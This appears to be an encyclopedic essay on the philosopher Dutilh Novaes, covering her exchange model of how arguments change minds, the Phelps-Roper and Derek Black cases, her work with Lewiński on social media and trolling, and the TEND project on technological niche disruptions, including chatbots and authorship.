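Prover and Skeptic have already agreed to talk, and they follow the same rules. Dutilh Novaes accepts that argument reliably improves people's views only in favourable conditions, for example among mathematicians. In her next project she turned to arguments about politics, religion and public health, where people often do not listen.

In *Can arguments change minds?*, Dutilh Novaes (2023) argues that John Stuart Mill was too optimistic in believing that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument" if people can speak freely. People tend to ignore evidence against their firmest beliefs, explain it away or dismiss whoever presents it, and talking to like-minded people can make them more extreme. Even without censorship, arguments from marginalised groups get less attention. She concedes that the evidence is mixed, and cites Mercier and the political scientist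 Alexander Coppock, who argue that people regularly update their views, even on politics.

Her alternative is to treat argumentation as an exchange in which both sides give and receive something. She first set this out in a 2020 paper on trust, drawing on social exchange theory, which sociologists and psychologists have developed since the late 1950s to explain how people weigh the costs and rewards of dealing with one another. Following an argument costs time and effort, so people are selective. An epistemic exchange has three stages:

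1. **Attention.** The argument has to reach the person. Censorship or a narrow circle of contacts can prevent this, and so can the sheer number of other messages.
2. **Trust.** People cannot engage with everyone they notice, so they choose. They consider whether a source is competent and whether it means them well. When two sources disagree, trusting one often means distrusting the other.
3. **Engagement with content.** Only now does the person examine the argument itself. Both sides may learn something, but the person may still refuse to change their mind.

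Philosophers who follow Mill concentrate on engagement, where the quality of the argument counts. On Dutilh Novaes's model, a good argument often fails before that stage. Someone who suspects that drug companies care only about profit may refuse to look at studies showing that a vaccine is safe, so better studies will not help. Dutilh Novaes calls the suspicion "not entirely unreasonable", and thinks it can make sense to ignore a source that seems to wish one harm. An exchange can also fail at engagement, the last stage, if the two sides have so little in common that they talk past each other.

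### From Westboro to Twitter

Her main example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, a congregation founded by her grandfather and notorious for picketing funerals with anti-gay signs. She attended ordinary state schools, where she presumably met more tolerant views, but they had little effect on her. The church had taught her to regard outsiders as wicked, so the main obstacle was distrust rather than a lack of attention.

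In 2009 she joined Twitter to spread the church's message. She was beginning to doubt its detailed predictions about the end of the world, which seemed to have little support in the Bible, and she started debating with Jewish users, including David Abitbol, a web designer in Jerusalem. The debates were fierce but eventually became friendly, and to her surprise she began to care what these people thought of her. Some of them knew the Bible well, and through discussions with them she came to see inconsistencies in the church's teachings. She left in November 2012 with her younger sister and lost nearly all contact with her family.

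Dutilh Novaes uses this case to explain why exposure to other views is often not enough to change someone's mind. Phelps-Roper came across ideas that conflicted with her own both at school and on Twitter, but only those on Twitter came from people she had grown to respect. Her habit of settling questions by careful argument from scripture also helped. Someone who thinks every opinion is equally valid would have had no reason to give up their own.

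Her other main case is Derek Black, whose father founded the white supremacist website Stormfront. When other students at Black's college found out, most broke off contact, but a small group of Jewish students invited Black to their Shabbat dinners. Over a year or two, some of the guests answered Black's claims about race and intelligence with better and more recent studies, and Black gave the claims up one at a time.

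Hill (2024), in *The relevance of belief outsourcing to whether arguments can change minds*, offered a different explanation of such cases. Drawing on the philosopher Neil Levy, he argued that people may change their beliefs by "outsourcing" them, or relying on others instead of working things out for themselves. Phelps-Roper and Black both made new friends and considered new arguments during the same period, so the friendships alone may have changed their minds.

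This is a serious objection, because on Dutilh Novaes's own model trust comes before engagement. When an argument succeeds, the listener usually also trusts someone whose beliefs they could simply have adopted. Black's step-by-step retreat looks more like a response to arguments, but the evidence for it is Black's own account. Dutilh Novaes had warned that people often do not know why they changed their minds, and that the real cause may be a wish to belong. In a better test, equally trusted people would offer strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion. If the strong arguments changed more minds, trust could not be the whole explanation.

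She has also applied the model to Dutch public opinion about Black Pete, the assistant of St Nicholas in the December festivities, who was traditionally played in blackface. She reports that about 95% of the Dutch population viewed the character positively some ten years before her 2023 paper, and that at least a third had since come to find it unacceptable. In Cardiff University's *Changing minds through argumentation*, she and her co-authors suggest that some former supporters changed their minds by listening to critics, who explained how the tradition was connected to Dutch colonial history. Here too it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from that of changing social norms.

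Dutilh Novaes claims only that arguments sometimes change minds, and that this takes time and effort on both sides. Truth has no built-in advantage in her model, since conspiracy theories spread through the same channels of attention and trust, and bad arguments can also change minds. Even someone who notices an argument, trusts its source and thinks it through can still reject it.

### *Reason and Power in Argumentation*

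According to her description for NIAS, the book *Reason and Power in Argumentation* presents this project's main findings and analyses how reason and power interact when people argue, and how power relates to knowledge. The exchange model already includes power, because a speaker's social position affects who notices an argument and who takes it seriously.

The book still appears to be forthcoming. Dutilh Novaes expected it in the second half of 2026, and her website also gives 2026. But Olnon's interview, published on 13 November 2026, lists it as a 280-page Cambridge University Press book dated 2027.

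## How she came to write about AI and language models

Dutilh Novaes came to AI through her work on the internet. She developed a model of how attention and trust affect whose arguments people consider, applied it to social media, and then began a project with colleagues on disruptive technologies, including chatbots. Her known public comments on AI itself are brief and do not amount to a theory of large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as those behind ChatGPT that learn to produce language from large amounts of text.

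### From argument to social media

In 2021 she and Jeroen de Ridder published a chapter, "Is fake news old news?". She then wrote a longer study of online conversation, *The Many-to-Many Model* (2025), with Marcin Lewiński, a philosopher in Lisbon. The study argues that philosophers have relied on two pictures of communication, and that neither fits social media. They wrote the first version before Twitter became X in July 2023.

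One picture of communication is a dialogue between two people, as when Socrates questions someone in Plato's works. If the listener misunderstands, the speaker can notice and correct the mistake. The other picture is a speaker or writer addressing a crowd that mostly cannot answer. Philosophers since Plato have distrusted this kind of communication because nobody can interrupt with a critical question. On social media, thousands of people can answer, but their replies split into separate discussions, and the person who posted has little control over who reads the post or how they take it.

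Such many-to-many conversations also happen offline, for example at family dinners, but they soon become unmanageable as more people join. A parliament can hold one only because it has a suitable room, microphones and strict rules about who speaks when. Online platforms remove many of these limits, and their designers can change a conversation through the software, for instance by limiting the length of posts.

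Lewiński and Dutilh Novaes then went through the three stages of epistemic exchange. Attention depends partly on algorithms that companies use to keep people online for as long as possible, so even someone who chooses carefully whom to follow does not fully control what they see. Trust is harder to establish because many users are anonymous strangers, and a user has to guess whether a critic is sincere, a troll or a bot. At the engagement stage, people usually address both one person and a silent audience, and cannot assume that everyone has the same background knowledge.

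They also use the model to explain why people chase likes and followers. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen had argued that Twitter turns conversation into a game by scoring it, and that users start to care more about the score than about their original reasons for talking. Lewiński and Dutilh Novaes agreed, but added that users also need the points. A high score makes a user more visible and can serve as a reference, since someone who gets a reply from a stranger may check whether people they respect follow that stranger. Without a high score, a user may write something true and careful that nobody reads. If this is right, advising people to ignore the score will not help much, because those who do will lose their audience.

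Their other example is trolling. Suppose someone posts an outrageous claim about migrants. Some readers take it seriously and argue back, while the troll's friends know it isn't serious and enjoy the angry replies. Other philosophers had classed trolling as a type of speech act, something people do by speaking, such as promising. Lewiński and Dutilh Novaes compared it to lying, which is an abuse of a speech act. A liar appears to make an ordinary assertion but breaks the rule that speakers should believe what they assert. A troll likewise appears serious to one group while inviting another to recognise the pretence, and so turns the two against each other.

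They think trolling makes sense only as communication among many people. This is convincing for public trolling, but less so when someone provokes a stranger in private messages purely for their own amusement. Many people would call that trolling too, although no second group shares the joke.

Chatbots appear in the chapter only in a list of those people interact with online. Lewiński and Dutilh Novaes did not discuss LLMs, or whether a person can trust a chatbot the way people trust one another.

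### The project on disruptive technologies

AI has a larger place in Technological Niche Disruptions (TEND), the NWO project that Dutilh Novaes leads with Guido Löhr, an assistant professor of logic and AI at VU Amsterdam. They were using the name before they had the grant. PhilEvents' *Technological Niche Disruptions* described the project's first workshop, at VU on 5 and 6 December 2024, as an attempt to understand technological change from an ecological and evolutionary perspective. Löhr organised the workshop with Sabrina Coninx, another VU philosopher.

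Dutilh Novaes spoke on the second day about "The Disruptions of Epistemic Spaces: The Case of Internet Technology". Other speakers dealt with AI more directly, including Ivar Kolvoort, who discussed writing and learning with AI in education. The programme also included a talk on disruptive technologies in the ancient Near East.

The grant was awarded in 2025. VU Amsterdam's *SSH Open Competition M 2024 funding for promising researchers* (2025), published on 4 July, lists TEND among eleven funded projects involving the university. The short description of the project does not mention AI. Its example is fossil fuels, which made production and transport more efficient but also caused catastrophic climate change. Dutilh Novaes and Löhr want to find out how societies can best manage such disruptions.

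Chatbots do appear in the advertisement for a doctoral position on the project, due to start in February 2026. AcademicTransfer's *PhD Position in Philosophy* describes two case studies. One compares how the printing press and the internet disrupted the spaces in which people acquire and share knowledge. The other is about how chatbots such as ChatGPT challenge the concepts of "communication" and "authorship".

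The doctoral candidate could work on the internet case, the chatbot case or both, in close collaboration with Dutilh Novaes and Löhr. The advertisement does not divide the cases between the two leaders. Dutilh Novaes's workshop talk closely matches the internet case, while Löhr has written mostly about concepts, which suits the chatbot case. She may work more on the internet than on chatbots, but this is only a guess from their earlier work. Her website lists the philosophy of technology among her general interests, not her main fields.

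### What a technology disrupts

TEND's central idea, niche construction, comes from biology. Organisms, including people, change the environment to which they must then adapt, as birds do when they build nests. The project uses "niche" to mean a relation, the settled way in which a creature or group deals with its surroundings, rather than a place. TEND's *Technological Niche Disruptions* describes human niches as inherently technological, and therefore prone to disruption by new technology.

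Coninx and Löhr (2025), in *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies*, developed this idea in detail. Dutilh Novaes did not co-write the paper, but TEND builds on it. Coninx and Löhr define a technological niche disruption as a process, brought about through technology, that interrupts or overturns a person's or group's stable pattern of dealing with their environment. The people affected have to establish a new pattern by changing their surroundings, moving elsewhere or changing themselves, and a small adjustment is not enough.

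These disruptions vary in scale. Over many thousands of years, the control of fire changed what people ate, gave them more time together after dark and affected their bodies. Over a few generations, a new technology can change a society's institutions and concepts. Within a single life, a "deathbot", a chatbot that imitates a dead person, may interfere with how someone grieves. At the smallest scale, a notification can break someone's concentration for a moment.

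Because a niche is a relation, the same technology can disrupt one person and barely affect another. A notification may derail someone who is easily distracted but hardly bother the person at the next desk. Coninx and Löhr wrote in the abstract of their preprint that disruptive technologies "are" niche disruptions. In the published version, *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026), they changed "are" to "cause". The new wording fits their definition better, because they define a disruption as a process, which rules out calling a chatbot one.

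Their clearest example is how the mechanical ventilator disrupted the concept of death. Before ventilators, a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working would soon stop breathing, and the heart would stop too, so people rarely had to ask which of these events counted as death. Ventilators let doctors keep the heart beating in a patient with no brain activity. Such a patient was neither clearly alive nor clearly dead under the old distinction, and the concept of "brain death" emerged in response.

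Coninx and Löhr think that generative AI, including LLMs, is having a similar effect on the concept of an author. Readers could once assume that whoever signed a text had chosen its words and could explain them. Someone who signs a text drafted by a chatbot may not have chosen its words and may be unable to explain them. It is therefore unclear whether to call this person the author, which affects whom readers should praise for the text or blame for its mistakes.

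Coninx and Löhr do not treat disruption as all or nothing. They compare technologies on five dimensions, four of them from the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, and suggest that generative AI may be particularly disruptive on all five:

- **Depth:** it changes what people understand an author to be.
- **Range:** it affects healthcare, education, science and personal relationships.
- **Pace:** a technology can develop faster than people can make sense of it.
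- **Reversibility:** society is unlikely to undo its effects.
- **Meaningfulness:** it raises the question of what a genuine relationship with another being is.

These examples are illustrative rather than measured, and the dimensions make the definition harder to apply. If disruption comes in degrees, there has to be a threshold above which change counts as overturning a niche. Two people could agree about everything chatbots have changed in a newspaper office and still disagree about whether its niche has been disrupted.

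The ventilator is also an easier case than authorship in one respect, since a new concept did emerge. For texts written with AI, people could widen the meaning of "author", invent a new word, or keep the old meaning and expect writers to disclose the help they had, and the theory of niches does not settle which they should choose.

Coninx and Löhr warn that a new concept may not be an improvement. Dating apps and smartphones with cameras have arguably led to more people sharing intimate images of others without consent. Victims needed a name for what had happened to them, but the name that caught on, "revenge porn", reflects the perpetrator's point of view. It suggests that the victim did something to deserve revenge, and describes the images as pornography.

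This is part of a wider argument about inequality. Adapting to a new technology takes skills and resources that some people lack, and those who benefit from a tool can sometimes impose it on those who do not. Coninx and Löhr accept that disruption can also help people. For example, assistive technology may require a disabled person to reorganise daily life but leave them with surroundings that suit them much better.

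They also acknowledge that niche construction theory alone cannot show whether a change is good. Someone first has to say what the niche should be suitable for, such as wellbeing, autonomy or success at a particular task, and moral judgments require still more. A chatbot that helps an office produce reports faster might be an improvement by one of these standards and a loss by another. TEND aims to find the best way to manage disruptions, so it will need an account of what people ought to value as well as a theory of how they adapt.

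### Her own remarks on AI and automation

Dutilh Novaes came closest to connecting AI with her work on deduction in a talk on 22 May 2025, at an Amsterdam symposium on mathematical proof "from Euclid to AI". ILLC's *Symposium Proofs* lists her as a speaker in the evening programme, which was for a broader audience.

Her subject was the dialogue between Prover and Skeptic, from ancient Greece to recent mathematics. According to the abstract in KNAW's *Proofs*, she thinks the dialogical nature of proof has been stable for millennia but "may now change in view of recent developments in computational mathematics". She did not say there which developments she meant or what the change would be.

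The other talks give some idea of what she might have had in mind. María Inés de Frutos Fernández described a joint effort to write out a famously difficult proof in Lean, software that checks each step. Johannes Schmitt discussed how mathematicians can use LLMs for routine tasks, such as lecture notes, and to look for proofs. Oliver Nash, who had worked at Google DeepMind, spoke about AlphaProof, an AI system that matched or beat more than 90% of the human contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024.

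Lean can check a proof that a person wrote, while AlphaProof can produce a proof for people to study. Her sentence in the abstract shows that she thinks technology could change the role of dialogue in proof, but it is not a prediction about AI in particular, because "computational mathematics" covers both kinds of tool.

Her other known remarks are shorter. In one she linked AI hype with colonialism, the subject of her NIAS project. In another, a November 2025 post about Turing and automation, she wrote that experts whose skills have been automated declare some other skill mysterious. For example, once software can handle vocabulary and grammar, a translator might call them the easy part and insist that the real art is an indefinable feel for style. Her observation is about how experts defend their status, and the translator may still be right, since a real skill can be hard to explain.
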